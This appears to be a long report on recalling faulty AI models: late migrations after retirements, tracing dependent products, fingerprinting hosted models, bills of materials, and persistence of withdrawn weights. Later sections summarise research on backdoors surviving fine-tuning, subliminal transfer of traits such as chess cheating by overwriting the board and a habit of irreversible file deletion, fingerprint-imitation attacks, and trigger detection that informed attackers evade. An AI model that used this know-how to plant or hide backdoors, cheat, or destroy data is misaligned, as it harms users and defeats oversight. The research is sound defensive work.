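A competent programmer can add six lines in minutes, so writing code can't explain a typical delay of several weeks. Developers probably didn't notice the problem or had other things to do. In 94% of the migrations they had to edit the program's source code because they had written the model's name into it instead of keeping it in a settings file. Kim recommends a settings file, which would have saved some editing, but somebody would still have had to know to change the setting.

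Line counts don't measure testing, which could easily take longer than the edit. Only 4.5% of the commit messages mentioned an evaluation or regression tests (checks that an update hasn't broken something that used to work), though 11% of the changes added checking code. The letter-drafting firm might change the model's name in five minutes and then spend weeks comparing drafts with patients' records.

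Few developers switched providers when a model was retired. Among the migrations whose messages named the new model, 8% moved to another provider, and another 16% added a second provider while keeping the first. Staying is easy in an ordinary retirement because the successor usually works in much the same way. But if poisoned training data had affected all of a provider's models, the usual successor would not solve the problem, and most of these projects would have had to switch providers for the first time.

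Kim also checked whether it helped to have an abstraction layer, which is code between an application and its models that lets developers change the model in one place (a later section covers its design). Only 115 migrations, or 3%, came from projects that already had a layer. Of those, 70% were late, compared with 72% in projects without one. Because the sample is small, the true late rate for projects with a layer could plausibly be anywhere from about 62% to 78%. Kim concludes that an existing layer makes the change smaller but no more timely. The raw medians don't show smaller changes, since projects with a layer added 20 lines and projects without one added 8, but projects with layers may be larger.

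This is a poor test of whether such layers work. If a layer had automatically moved an application to another model, the developer would not have needed to make an urgent commit. Kim would have counted a late migration if the developer deleted the old name months later, and nothing if the developer never changed it. The automatic search for layers also found fewer than half of those that the human coders identified.

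### Failures that nobody noticed

When a provider retires a model, an application that calls it usually gets an error. Programmers often write code that catches errors to keep the program from crashing, and this code can hide the model's retirement. The two coders found such silent failures in 14 of 180 genuine migrations, or 8%.

Some applications showed users an apologetic chat message, and others returned an empty result or fell back to a demonstration mode. One application that identified dog breeds answered "Golden Retriever" every time. A developer whose application used Gemini 2.0 Flash found that its AI analysis had been failing unnoticed for weeks after the shutdown.

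Kim could count only the silent failures that somebody discovered and reported, so 8% is probably too low. Because some failures are silent, a provider recalling a model can't assume its customers will notice the shutdown. If a provider shut down a model that was getting doses wrong, and the letter-drafting program responded to the resulting error by leaving the medication section blank, a hurried doctor might think the patient had no prescriptions.

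### How far to trust the 82%

The 82% figure overstates how many applications broke. A commit shows when somebody edited the code, not when the application last used the old model. Among genuine late migrations, the coders labelled only 40% as repairs to a working product. Another 45% were planned changes with no mention of a breakdown, and 14% tidied up lists of models. Many of these projects may not have been in active use. Multiplying 82% by 40% suggests that about a third of all migrations were late repairs of something that had visibly broken. This estimate is rough, partly because the coders' sample weighted providers equally, and the true share would be higher if some developers fixed a fault without mentioning it.

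Kim's method was also biased towards late changes. A developer repairing a failure is likely to name the retired model in the message, whereas one planning ahead may write only "update models", which the search would miss. Kim also used the provider's own shutdown date throughout, so a project could count as late while it still had working access through a cloud company. When Google shut down Gemini 3 Pro Preview in March 2026, it redirected the old name to a newer model, so a program using the old name could have kept running.

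The figure is probably also higher for public code than for commercial products, because GitHub has many student exercises and abandoned experiments, while a company with paying customers has more reason to watch for deprecations. Kim's finding that popularity made no difference counts against this a little, but GitHub stars are a poor measure of how many people would suffer from an outage.

Other limits make the data understate late migration. Kim could find only projects that eventually migrated, and including any that broke and stayed broken would raise both the late share and the typical delay. For recent retirements, some late changes had not yet happened. GitHub also limits search results, and Kim kept at most 200 to 300 for each search and period, so the busiest weeks after a shutdown are the most likely to be undercounted.

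The 82% is therefore a fair estimate of how often developers change public code late. The share of applications that failed while people were using them was probably much lower, though likely more than a third once the abandoned projects are included. The delays are more useful than the 82% for estimating *R*, but both mix urgent repairs with tidying that could wait.

### What companies' private systems add

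Evidence from inside companies is thin. *When Your LLM Reaches End-of-Life* (Casey, Roberts et al., 2026) describes how the software company Verint chose a replacement for the model in a commercial question-answering service that handles 5.3 million interactions a month in six regions. Human reviewers judged a limited set of answers, and the team used a statistical model to adjust cheaper automatic scores to match those judgements. The team compared candidate models' correctness, refusals and adherence to the required style. This is far more testing than most of Kim's projects showed, and it suggests that a careful company would spend most of its time on evaluation. But this is one company's account of a success, and the method requires that the replacement be available for testing before customers depend on it.

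Datadog's *State of AI Engineering* covers many more companies in less detail. Datadog, which sells software that monitors other programs, analysed records from more than 1,000 customers that use AI models in live products. It found that they adopt new models faster than they retire old ones, so a firm may have several generations in use at once. APMdigest's *AI Is Hitting Operational Limits* reports from the same research that 69% of the companies used three or more models. A company that uses several models already has a substitute if one is recalled, but it also has more places to check for the recalled model.

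About 5% of the model requests in Datadog's data failed, and capacity limits caused nearly 60% of those failures. All other causes, including retired models, therefore made roughly 2% of requests fail, so it is unlikely that many busy commercial applications were calling retired models at the time. Many small applications could still have been doing so, because one product with heavy traffic can make more requests than thousands of others. Datadog's customers also pay for monitoring, so they are better placed than most to notice a failure.

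Providers could measure how quickly customers replace a retired model. Failed requests to the model still reach the provider's servers, and most carry a key that identifies the customer, so a provider could count the accounts still calling the model on the day it stopped working and track how long each took to switch.

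## Finding every product that depends on a model

A provider can use its log of failed requests to identify the accounts still calling a recalled model, but one account may serve a dozen applications, and one of those applications may reach hundreds of organisations that have never dealt with the provider. Finding those organisations means tracing the model from company to company, and each company normally knows only its own suppliers and customers.

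### What each company in the chain can see

The Department of Veterans Affairs (VA) used a security tool from Andesite AI that accessed Claude through Amazon's Bedrock. This made the VA the last of four organisations in the chain. The table shows what each would ordinarily know if one version of Claude turned out to be faulty.

| Organisation | What it would know | What it usually would not know |
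|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, the provider | Which version is faulty, and that Amazon resells it | That Andesite or the VA uses it |
| Amazon, the reseller | Which accounts call that version, and how often | Which of Andesite's customers a request is for |
| Andesite, the product maker | Which features use the model, and who has bought them | That anything is wrong, until a supplier reports it |
| The VA, the final customer | Which staff use the product, and for what | Which model is inside, unless Andesite names it |

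According to AWS's documentation, the developers of models on Bedrock have no access to its logs or to customers' prompts, so Anthropic could not look up the VA there. A recall notice would have to pass from Anthropic to Amazon, then to Andesite, then to the VA. If each handover reached 90% of the organisations it should, 0.9³, or 73%, of final customers would hear about the recall. The delays would also add up, because Andesite could not start checking until Amazon had written to it.

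The VA might not have needed to wait, because it had named the model in its public inventory of AI uses. According to FedScoop, the entry attributed the tool to Andesite and mentioned "AWS Bedrock (via Claude Sonnet)". A search for "Claude" would have found the entry in seconds. But Sonnet is a family of models, so if only one version were faulty, the VA would still have had to ask Andesite which version the tool used.

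Other agencies' inventories were less useful. FedScoop reviewed the 2025 disclosures of 20 agencies and found that roughly half mentioned Claude or Anthropic. It said this was almost certainly an undercount. The inventories leave out national security uses, everything in the Department of Defense and most research. Some entries name a cloud company or a software supplier but no model. The Treasury did not list Claude, although its programmers were using it.

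### Searching public code for flagged models

Nguyen, Le and Babar (2026), in *Vulnerable Models in the AI Supply Chain*, worked in the other direction. They started with a list of suspect models and searched public records for anything that used them:

1. They took the names of 16,977 models on Hugging Face, the main site for sharing models, that the security company Protect AI had flagged by January 2026.
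2. They searched GitHub for files that contained exactly one of those names, and downloaded the matching files.
3. They checked whether the projects with matching files also published software packages that other people could install.
4. They used the tags on Hugging Face in which developers declare a "base model" to find models derived from the flagged ones.
5. They searched the code of Spaces, the applications that Hugging Face hosts for its users.

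| Where they looked | Flagged models found there | What depended on them |
|---|---|---|
| Code on GitHub | 3,757 | 21,313 references in 5,040 repositories |
| Software packages | 68 | 185 packages |
| Derived models | 136 | 419 models |
| Hosted applications | 657 | 1,239 applications |

More than three-quarters of the flagged models did not appear in GitHub code, while a few appeared very widely. One small model that classifies the sentiment of a text had over 655,000 downloads. Nguyen and colleagues found it in 449 repositories and 82 hosted applications, and it was the declared base of 24 other models. One of the repositories belongs to Activepieces, a tool for automating office work. Its developers include the model in a plug-in and publish the result as a container image, a ready-to-run copy of the software. A company that installed the image could be running the model without ever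 visiting Hugging Face.

Most of these flags probably have nothing to do with misaligned behaviour. Developers have often saved weights in a Python format called pickle, which can hold instructions as well as numbers. A computer that opens the file may run those instructions, so an attacker could use them to steal passwords before the model has answered a question. Nguyen and colleagues break down the flags for only 289 of the models. Of these, 237 had this kind of problem, 59 had unsafe operations that run while the model is in use, and none had a backdoor. An unsafe file is easier to fix than a misaligned model, since its publisher can save the same weights in a format that holds only numbers. The study is therefore good evidence of how far an investigator can trace a public model, but it provides very little evidence about how many models behave badly.

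The figures overcount dependants in one respect, because a name in a file doesn't prove that anyone runs the code. The most frequently referenced model, with 976 mentions, is a tiny one that Hugging Face made for testing software. The figures also undercount dependants, because the search could not cover private code. It also missed model names that a program assembles while running, and derived models whose makers had left the base-model tag blank. Nguyen and colleagues think the true exposure is probably larger than they measured.

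They also examined 1,156 Python files to see how developers load flagged models, and none of the recurring patterns included a check of the model file's hash or origin. Hugging Face advises developers to specify the exact revision of a model but doesn't require it. If the code gives only the model's name, it doesn't show which revision the product loaded. After a recall of one bad revision, every project that gives only the name might have loaded that revision.

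Where no tags exist, someone has to find dependent models by reading papers and model descriptions. Wang, Iranzad and colleagues (2024) did this for PLIP, a model for interpreting pathology images, in *Mitigating Downstream Model Risks via Model Provenance*. PLIP's developers had trained it partly on a dataset in which other researchers later found child abuse images, and had not rigorously filtered them out. Wang and colleagues identified four medical models that used PLIP. Each downstream model took at least two hours to review, and the whole search took more than 60 hours. At two hours each, the 419 derived models in the later study would take one person about 21 working weeks.

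### Models under another name

In March 2026 the coding-tool company Cursor launched Composer 2 and presented it as its own model. Reports soon followed that Cursor had built it on Kimi K2.5, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, and both companies confirmed them.

VentureBeat's *Cursor's Composer 2 was secretly built on a Chinese AI model* describes how a developer who posts as Fynn identified the model behind Composer 2 within hours of its launch. Fynn sent Cursor's traffic through a proxy, a program that records requests as they leave the computer, and found a model name that included "kimi-k2p5-rl". A Cursor executive confirmed the connection the same day. He said that about a quarter of the computing behind Composer 2 had gone into the Kimi base and the rest into Cursor's own training. eWeek's *Cursor AI Admits Composer 2 Was Built on Moonshot’s Kimi Tech* reports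 that co-founder Aman Sanger admitted that leaving Kimi out of the announcement was "a miss". Cursor reached the model through a third company, the hosting service Fireworks AI, according to a statement from Kimi's developer, Moonshot, reposted by Willison (2026).

A careful customer's inventory would have listed "Composer 2, supplied by Cursor", so if Moonshot had announced a fault in Kimi K2.5 that week, a search for Kimi would have found nothing. Customers could not have relied on Fynn's method either. The previous version of Composer blocked this kind of interception, and Cursor quickly blocked it again. Cursor could also have changed the name in the request before the launch, since it was only a label.

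Two US congressional committees later investigated Cursor's maker, Anysphere, along with Airbnb and DoorDash. Their joint report, published by the House Homeland Security Committee (2026), concludes that American companies already use Chinese open-weight models widely but that "much of that use is hard to track". The investigation took seven months, and the committees could request internal documents, which a model's developer could not do.

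Spending records would not have helped much. Airbnb runs customised versions of Alibaba's Qwen models for about 80,000 exchanges a day with guests and hosts, but neither it nor DoorDash had paid any Chinese developer, according to IANS's *US lawmakers warn of dependence on Chinese AI* (2026). DoorDash reported using 25 Chinese model families, counting only those that had cost at least $5,000 each to run. That count would leave out a cheap model that runs once a week, even if it approved refunds.

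Smalley (2026), in *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke*, reports the committees' warning that removing such models later would take years and cost taxpayers billions. The committees were arguing for American alternatives, and their forecast relies on a comparison with Huawei and ZTE network equipment, which Congress funded a $5 billion programme to replace. That comparison probably overstates the cost, since replacing a model doesn't involve sending engineers to rural radio masts and could cost much less per site. It probably also understates how hard the models would be to find, because a developer can rename a model and pass it on inside another product, whereas a mast stays where the carrier put it.

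### Identifying a model without records

Investigators with access to the weights can start by hashing the file. This finds exact copies of the recalled model but misses every fine-tuned or compressed version. A hash also can't show how a model was made. Cesarano and Monperrus (2026), in *The Grand Software Supply Chain of AI Systems*, explain that nobody can repeat a training run and get exactly the same weights, so investigators can't check the hash by retraining the model.

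Comparing the weights themselves works better for derived models. Training starts from random numbers, so two models with separate starting points have unrelated weights even if they learned from the same data, whereas a fine-tuned model stays close to its parent. In *Independence Tests for Language Models* (2025), Zhu, Ahmed and colleagues made *T* copies of one model and shuffled the internal units of each in a way that doesn't affect its answers. They then counted how many of the copies, *k*, looked at least as similar to the other model as the original did. The probability of so close a match between unrelated models is at most

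(*k* + 1) / (*T* + 1).

In one study, a test for whether two models are related correctly identified every related pair among the 210 possible pairs of 21 open models. The test needs both models' weights, so the provider of a hosted model would have to run it or let someone else do so.

Without the weights, investigators can only send requests and study the answers. The model name in an API request does not prove which model answered, because, as *One Token Is Enough* (2026) points out, a seller can substitute a cheaper model and keep the difference. Statistical tests compare many answers with those from a known copy of the model. They might measure how often a model gives each possible one-word answer to a trivial question or, as in *KBF* (2026), identify each model by the limits of its knowledge.

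In one such test, cited in *One Token Is Enough*, 11 of 31 commercial services offering Llama models gave answers that did not fit the published weights, though some may have been running a compressed copy of the right model. "Shadow APIs", unofficial services that resell access to well-known models, did worse. About 45.8% of those audited in *Real Money, Fake Models* (2026) failed the identity check, and *Which Model Is Actually Serving You?* (2026) reports that one service sold as GPT-5 had the fingerprint of a small Chinese model. A customer of one of these services might wrongly believe that it had escaped a recall, or that it was affected by one.

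Detection is harder when a service uses the recalled model for only some of its requests. If it sends a share *ε* of them to that model, the chance that *n* test requests reach it at least once is

1 − (1 − *ε*)ⁿ.

If a service sends 10% of its requests to the model, a tester needs 22 requests for a 90% chance of reaching it, or 230 if the share is 1%. One odd answer rarely proves that the model is there, so a real test needs many more requests. *API-TAIL* (2026) reports detecting a 10% substitution with a few hundred requests, which cost cents, and a few minutes of computing. The test also stayed within its false-alarm limit on all 26 honest services tried. That is encouraging, but with only 26 services, the 95% confidence bound still allows the test to exceed that limit on up to about one honest service in nine.

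When few products use the recalled model, even a test with a low error rate can flag more products wrongly than correctly. Suppose investigators test 1,000 products, ten of which use the model, and the test catches 95% of the products that use it and wrongly flags 2% of the rest. They would correctly flag nine or ten products and wrongly flag about 20. These results are good enough for deciding whom to question, but not for shutting a product down.

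A recall would also use these tests for a harder task than they were designed for. They mostly check whether a service is providing the model it claims to, and the tester has to be able to choose the prompts. A hospital that uses the letter-drafting program can only submit patients' notes and read the finished letters, which also reflect the firm's instructions and filters. These tests may miss a backdoor, as other tests do. *Your "Pro" LLM Subscription May Actually Be "Free"* (2026) describes an attack in which a dishonest seller trains a weak model to imitate the fingerprint of a better one.

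### Models in bills of materials

Asking the product maker for a list is much easier. A software bill of materials is a machine-readable list of a product's components, usually in SPDX or CycloneDX format. CycloneDX added machine-learning models as a type of component in 2023, and SPDX added a set of fields for AI in 2024. Both formats can record a model's supplier, version and hash, and the models it was derived from. CycloneDX can also list outside services, which suits a hosted model because the customer has no file to hash.

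In June 2025 the G7's cybersecurity working group set out a shared vision for bills of materials that would cover AI models and their data. In August 2025 the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) published a draft update to the minimum contents of a software bill of materials, which would add a hash for each component. Whether a customer can demand such a list depends mostly on its contract, as discussed later under legal powers.

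A format for listing a product's components still has to be filled in. Ordinary software components are easy to list because developers declare them in a standard file so that a program can install them. Cesarano and Monperrus assembled a typical set of 48 open-source AI projects and counted 11,508 packages that it needed, directly or indirectly. But a model often enters a product as a name in the source code or a settings file, which tools that list packages may not check. Nguyen and colleagues note that programmers get automatic warnings when a package they use has a known flaw, but that no comparable mechanism warns them about a model.

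They suggest publishing machine-readable records of faulty models, based on a system called VEX. With VEX, a software maker states whether a flaw in a listed component affects its product, so customers don't have to investigate every match. In a model recall, the letter-drafting firm could tell its forty hospitals at once that the program was affected, not affected or still under investigation.

A useful list would also include anything that depends on the particular model. Cesarano and Monperrus give the examples of adapters, which are small files of added weights that work only with the base model they were trained for, and prompts written for one model's style of output. Current tools don't record these dependencies, so a firm that looks up only the model won't discover them until it tries to replace the model.

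### A sample record and a recall query

Suppose the letter-drafting firm uses a second, smaller model to copy each medicine and dose from the patient's notes. The firm made it by fine-tuning a downloaded model called Alder. Its record might look like this, with all names invented:

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Product | Discharge Letters 4.2 |
| Model and version | DoseReader 1.3 |
| Weight hash | 9f2c…71ae |
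| Parent model | Alder 2.1 |
| Supplier of the parent | Northbank AI |
| Delivery route | Derived model on the firm's own servers |
| Owner | Head of clinical software, with an on-call number |
| Fallback | Staff copy the medicines by hand |
| Last confirmed | 3 December 2026, from the request log |

Northbank AI then announces that Alder 2.1 contains a backdoor and publishes the hash of the faulty file. The firm searches its records as follows:

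1. It looks for Alder 2.1, by name and by hash, among the models in its products. It finds nothing, because DoseReader has its own name and fine-tuning changed the hash.
2. It looks for Alder 2.1 among the parent models and finds DoseReader 1.3.
3. It looks for models whose parent is DoseReader, then for models derived from those, and continues until a search finds nothing new.
4. It lists every product that contains one of these models, with its owner and fallback, and runs the same search on any fallback that is itself a model.

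The owner of Discharge Letters can now switch to copying by hand while someone checks whether DoseReader inherited the backdoor. If the firm had left the parent field empty, the search would have stopped after the first step and wrongly found no affected products. A search for Kimi would have misled Cursor's customers in the same way.

The record for the hosted model that drafts the letters would have no hash, so the firm would have to rely on the provider's version name. Some providers offer a general name that always points to their latest model. If the firm uses one, it also needs the dates when the underlying model changed, so it can tell which letters the faulty version wrote.

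### Two earlier searches

In November 2022 the White House budget office told federal agencies to list the systems whose cryptography a quantum computer could break. The first lists were due in May 2023, and agencies have to make new ones every year until 2035. They started with their most important systems and recorded details such as the algorithm, its purpose, the key length and the vendor.

This search had two advantages that a model recall would lack. It began years before anyone expected a practical attack, so agencies could start with incomplete lists and improve them. Automated tools can also detect much of the cryptography in use, because it shows in the opening messages of encrypted connections. The tools are less useful for cryptography inside a sealed device or a supplier's software, so agencies have to ask the vendor, which is slower. Most of the search for a model would also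 require asking vendors.

The search for Log4j was closer to an emergency recall. Log4j is a free library that Java programs use to keep logs. In December 2021 a flaw in it, called Log4Shell, became public. An attacker who got a program to log specially written text, for example by typing it into a login form, could make the program download and run the attacker's code. Many organisations did not know where they had Log4j, because their programmers had never chosen it. It had come inside another library, often several layers down.

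Google's researchers initially overcounted the Java packages affected by the Log4j flaw, even though they had a database of the dependencies among published packages. They reported more than 35,000, then cut the figure to about 17,000 within days because only one of Log4j's two main components had the flaw. A recall notice could similarly overstate the number of affected products if it named a family of models when only one version was faulty.

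One US cabinet department spent 33,000 hours responding to the Log4j vulnerability, roughly a year's work for 16 people, according to a July 2022 report by the Cyber Safety Review Board, a panel of government and industry experts. The hours include repairs as well as searching, so they are an upper limit on the time a better inventory could have saved. The board expected vulnerable copies to remain in use for a decade or longer.

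The security company Tenable found the flaw on 10% of the machines and other assets it scanned in December 2021, and on 2.5% in October 2022. On 29% of the vulnerable assets, the flaw came back after the owner had completely removed it, for instance because somebody installed new software that contained a vulnerable version. Another company, Veracode, reported that 2.8% of the applications it scanned in late 2023 still had the flaw. Firms would therefore need to search repeatedly after a model recall, because restoring a backup or reinstalling an old container image a month later may bring the model back.

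### Are incomplete lists worth keeping?

One objection to relying on inventories for a recall is that they are never complete and soon go out of date. The federal AI inventories support this objection. They have gaps, and NASA's 2025 inventory still listed Sonnet 3.5, which Anthropic had retired from its own API in October 2025. A cloud company may still have been serving the model, or the entries may have been out of date.

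How quickly a list goes out of date depends on how often its owner refreshes it. Suppose products change models at random times, on average *c* times between one refresh and the next. The share of entries that are wrong on an average day is then

1 − (1 − *e*^(−*c*)) / *c*.

If a product changes models once a year and the firm updates its list once a year, about 37% of the entries are wrong. With monthly updates, the share falls to about 4%. Annual updates are therefore too infrequent for a recall, though even an old entry usually identifies the right product and someone to call. The dangerous entries are those that wrongly show a product as unaffected, because nobody will check it again.

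Records made from live traffic solve much of this problem. If a firm sends its requests through a gateway, the gateway can log which model received each one, so the record is current to the minute. The log also includes uses that nobody declared, such as an experiment a programmer left running. Fynn's proxy was a small version of the same idea.

But traffic monitoring detects only what passes the point of measurement, so it can miss dependencies that declared lists can include. A hospital that monitors its own network sees a connection to the letter-drafting firm, but not the firm's request to its provider. A model running on a laptop or in an isolated installation may send no traffic. A fallback model doesn't appear in traffic until it is used, and a program that runs once a quarter has only about a one in three chance of appearing in a 30-day log.

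Firms with both kinds of record can use them to estimate what each one misses. If the declared list contains *D* products that use a model, the traffic log shows *L*, and *B* appear in both, the total is approximately

*D* × *L* / *B*.

Biologists use the same formula to estimate how many fish are in a lake after catching and marking some of them. With 60 products on the list, 80 in the log and 48 in both, the estimate is 100. The firm knows of 92, so it has probably missed about eight. The formula assumes that being on the list doesn't make a product any more or less likely to appear in the log. That is doubtful, because a forgotten program that rarely runs will tend to be missing from both, so the true number is likely to be higher than 100.

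## Downloaded copies and derived models

Even a perfect inventory would not let a publisher recall open weights, because deleting the download page doesn't affect existing copies. A program that uses a model from Hugging Face usually downloads the files once, stores them on disk and reads them from there when it restarts. A server that already has the files therefore normally keeps working after the deletion, although a newly built one can't fetch the model.

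### Two withdrawn models

On 15 April 2024 Microsoft researchers published WizardLM-2, a family of language models, and deleted it within hours. In an apology the next day, quoted by Android Authority, they said they had "accidentally missed" toxicity testing, which checks a model for abusive output. By then several people had downloaded the model and re-uploaded it, according to 404 Media's *Microsoft Deleted Its LLM Because It Didn’t Get a Safety Test*.

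Copies of WizardLM 2 remained available after its withdrawal. One re-upload, Hugging Face's *WizardLM 2 8x22B*, showed 9,808 downloads in a month in mid-2026, and a commercial host still offered the model that May (Featherless' *WizardLM-2-8x22B*, 2024). Five weeks after the withdrawal, somebody published a version altered to refuse fewer requests (Featherless' *WizardLM-2-7B-abliterated*, 2024). By then, a hosting company had launched the original under the name "mixtral-8x22b-finetuned", after the model Microsoft had started from (OctoAI's *Toxicity test results for WizardLM 2 8x22B*), so a search for "WizardLM" would have missed it.

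Stable Diffusion 1.5, an image generator, had a more serious problem. In December 2023 Stanford researchers reported that LAION, an index of online images and captions used to train such models, contained links to child sexual abuse images. LAION's operators took the dataset down at once and released a version eight months later with more than 2,000 links removed, but this didn't change the models already trained on it. David Thiel, who wrote the Stanford report, called for the withdrawal of "tainted models", according to ABC News' *Child abuse images removed from AI image-generator training source, researchers say*. Stable Diffusion 1.5 stayed on Hugging Face until late August 2024, when the company Runway removed it, calling this a "planned deprecation" of models it no longer maintained.

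A community group had put the model back within about ten days. The group's Hugging Face page showed 3.77 million beside the model in April 2025 and 2.36 million in November. Hugging Face normally shows the past month's downloads there. The number of users is probably far smaller, because automated systems may download a model again each time they run.

Runway's deletion briefly broke some programs, until users switched to the same weights under a different name. When a user asked for help with an error message in aki0327's *[License Agreement Error] runwayml/stable-diffusion-v1-5 returns 404*, another user recommended the group's copy. CaioXapelaum's *Update SD1.5 code samples as runawayml/stable-diffusion-v-1-5 is deprecated* (2024) proposed replacing two lines to repair one project that builds on the model.

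Neither publisher told holders to delete their copies. Microsoft had skipped a test but had not announced a fault, and Runway cited maintenance. The two cases are therefore good evidence that copies survive a quiet withdrawal, but we can't infer much from them about how many people would ignore an urgent warning. Researchers also kept using copies of two datasets, Microsoft's MS-Celeb-1M, a collection of face photographs, and Duke University's DukeMTMC, a collection of surveillance video, after the publishers took them down in 2019.

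### What a derived model takes from its parent

A fine-tuned model starts as a complete copy of its parent. If *W*₀ is one of the parent's tables of weights, further training changes it to *W*₀ + Δ*W*. Many developers use a cheaper method called LoRA (low-rank adaptation), which leaves *W*₀ alone and trains a small adapter made of two narrow tables *B* and *A*:

*W* = *W*₀ + (*α*/*r*)*BA*.

The constant *α* scales the change, and the rank *r* limits how complicated it can be. With either method, whatever caused the fault in *W*₀ remains unless the new training happens to cancel it.

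Merging combines the weights of two models. The simplest method is a weighted average, *λW*₁ + (1 − *λ*)*W*₂. If the first model is faulty and *λ* is 0.3, its weights contribute 30% to the average. The fault may become too weak to notice, but it does not necessarily shrink in proportion.

Compression stores each weight less precisely. A 4-bit version, for example, rounds every weight to one of 16 levels. *WizardLM-2-8x22B-GGUF* on Hugging Face offers 2-bit to 8-bit versions of the withdrawn model. These versions are meant to behave like the original, so a compressed copy should count as the recalled model even though its hash is different.

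In distillation, a developer trains one model to imitate another's answers, or the probabilities it gives to each possible next word. The new model may contain none of the original's weights. Developers also use generated data more loosely, for instance by having one model write thousands of practice questions for another. This practice is now so common that if a recall covered every model trained this way, recalling one popular model could affect much of the industry.

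Some faults are in the model file rather than the weights. For example, some models derived from the sentiment classifier that Nguyen and colleagues traced had inherited its unsafe file format.

Faults planted in a model can survive fine-tuning for an unrelated task. *MetaBackdoor* (2026) reports one that still worked about 40% of the time after fine-tuning, while the model did its new task almost exactly as well as one fine-tuned from a clean model. A firm that tested only its product's performance on that task would have missed the fault.

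### Subliminal learning

It is more surprising that faults can pass through generated data that seems to have nothing to do with them. Alex Cloud and colleagues described this in 2025 and called it subliminal learning. Feng, Springer and colleagues (2026), in *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning*, repeated the basic experiment:

1. They told a model that it loved cats and asked it to continue lists of numbers.
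2. They threw away every answer that contained anything except numbers.
3. They fine-tuned a fresh copy of the same base model on 25,800 of the remaining lists.
4. They asked the new model for its favourite animal.

With the smallest possible adapter, the new model named the cat 87% of the time, compared with 3% when all the weights were retrained.

Harmful behavior can pass between models in the same way as a preference for cats. In *Beyond Owls*, Dubiński, Sztyber-Betley and colleagues (2026) made a model cheat at computer chess, for instance by overwriting the board, then trained another copy of the model on lists of numbers that the cheating model had generated. After this training, the second model tried to cheat in 58.3% of games, up from 10.9%. Training on numbers from a model that had not been made to cheat did not have this effect.

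Dang, Xie and Younis (2026), in *Subliminal Transfer of Unsafe Behaviors in AI Agent Distillation*, studied something closer to a commercial product. They trained an agent to delete files and accounts, then had it write 400 plans for safe tasks such as listing a directory. They filtered out every plan that mentioned deletion and trained a new agent on the rest. On tasks where either deletion or a milder action was reasonable, the new agent chose deletion 35.5% of the time, compared with 1.2% for the same model without this training.

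Part of that increase came from the form of the plans, which taught the new agent to act without investigating. A control agent, identical except that its parent preferred reversible actions, still chose deletion 6.9% of the time. When Dang and colleagues then let the agents investigate and carry out their actions, the child of the deleting agent irreversibly destroyed something in 33.9% of episodes, compared with 11.2% for the control agent and 6.4% for the untrained model. An AI auditor had found only one suspicious plan among 1,200, and removing it did not help. But the results varied a lot between training runs. The 35.5% average came from three runs, at 59.8%, 8.8% and 37.8%.

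Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, argued that the whole effect was a fragile by-product of how researchers trained their adapters. Feng and colleagues later showed that the pattern behind this claim disappears when researchers tune the speed of training separately for each adapter size. Nief and colleagues were still right that transfer often fails. The table lists the main conditions under which it failed, along with contrary results.

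| Condition | Where transfer failed | Where it happened anyway |
|---|---|---|
| Parent and child have different base models | A love of owls did not pass from GPT-4.1 to a Qwen model | Feng and colleagues found weak transfer |
| Developer retrains all the weights | 3% named the cat after 25,800 lists | Transfer was strong after 500,000 lists |
| The models are Llama 3.1 | Nief and colleagues found no transfer of animal preferences | Dang and colleagues found that the deletion habit passed |
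| The fault appears only after a trigger | None of the three agents trained by Dang and colleagues inherited it | A model trained by Dubiński and colleagues partly inherited one |

In the last of these exceptions, the parent model answered in French whenever a prompt contained a woman's name. The child model was trained only on numbers, yet it answered in French for 23.5% of prompts with a woman's name and for none with a man's name.

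A shared base model matters most when the data carry no meaning, as with number lists, and less when they are ordinary text. *Towards Identifying the Dataset Biases Causing Phantom Transfer* (2026) discusses biases that passed between unrelated families of models through filtered answers to everyday questions. Feng and colleagues attribute such cases to subtle traces of the bias that remain in the wording. Dang and colleagues also trained a Qwen model on plans from their Llama agent. The Qwen model's deletion rate rose from 16.2% to an average of 25.5% across three runs, though it fell in one of them.

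Nief and colleagues also found that whether a model shows an inherited trait can depend on its instructions. They trained a Qwen model on number lists from a parent model that favoured wolves, with a standing instruction that it was ChatGPT. When asked for its favourite animal under the same instruction, it mentioned wolves in 97.9% of answers. Without the instruction it did so in 13%, not far above the 8.9% for a model without this training. A firm checking a derived model for an inherited fault should therefore test it inside the finished product, with the product's own instructions.

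These experiments used fairly small models, and in nearly all of them the researchers had installed the trait on purpose. They show that a fault can pass through filtered data, but not how often an accidental fault would do so.

### Repairing instead of replacing

Repair is attractive because one corrected parent model might serve many products. *Mudjacking* (Liu, Reiter and Gong, 2024) describes an early method for models that turn an image or text into a list of numbers, which a customer's own program then sorts into categories. A backdoor in such a model makes any input containing the trigger look like it belongs to the category the attacker wants.

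A customer who notices a mistake sends the provider two inputs from the same category, one sorted wrongly (*x*_b) and one sorted correctly (*x*_r). The provider looks for the words or pixels that make the model treat the two so differently, and takes these to be the trigger *t*. It then adjusts the model from *h* to *h*′ so that three things hold as nearly as possible:

- *h*′(*x*_b) ≈ *h*′(*x*_r), which corrects the reported mistake;
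- *h*′(*x*) ≈ *h*(*x*) for clean inputs, which keeps everything else working;
- *h*′(*x* with *t*) ≈ *h*′(*x*), which stops the trigger from working on other inputs.

In tests on eleven datasets, repaired models handled inputs with the trigger about as accurately as clean ones. But someone must first notice the backdoor operating, and the method assumes that the customer's report is honest. Liu and colleagues also found that customers could not fix the problem by repairing only their own part of the system. Even after the provider repairs the shared model, customers may have to retrain their part because the repaired model produces different outputs. Anyone running a downloaded copy would also have to install the new version.

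A repair is harder to verify when nobody knows the trigger. Khilar (2026), in *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights*, found a way to read part of a trigger from a small model's weights. The method compares the suspect model with the clean base it came from and looks for words to which the changed weights respond unusually strongly. It identified part of the trigger in all 14 ordinary cases. But when Khilar took the role of an attacker who knew about the method, it failed every time, and the backdoor worked as well as before.

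After finding the trace, Khilar reset all the examined weights to their original values, but the backdoor still worked 97% of the time. In a recall, the base model may itself be compromised, so there may be no clean version to compare with. Khilar also cites proofs that an attacker who constructs the weights directly can hide a backdoor in some types of network from any practical inspection. These proofs may not apply to backdoors planted through ordinary training.

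### The case for open weights

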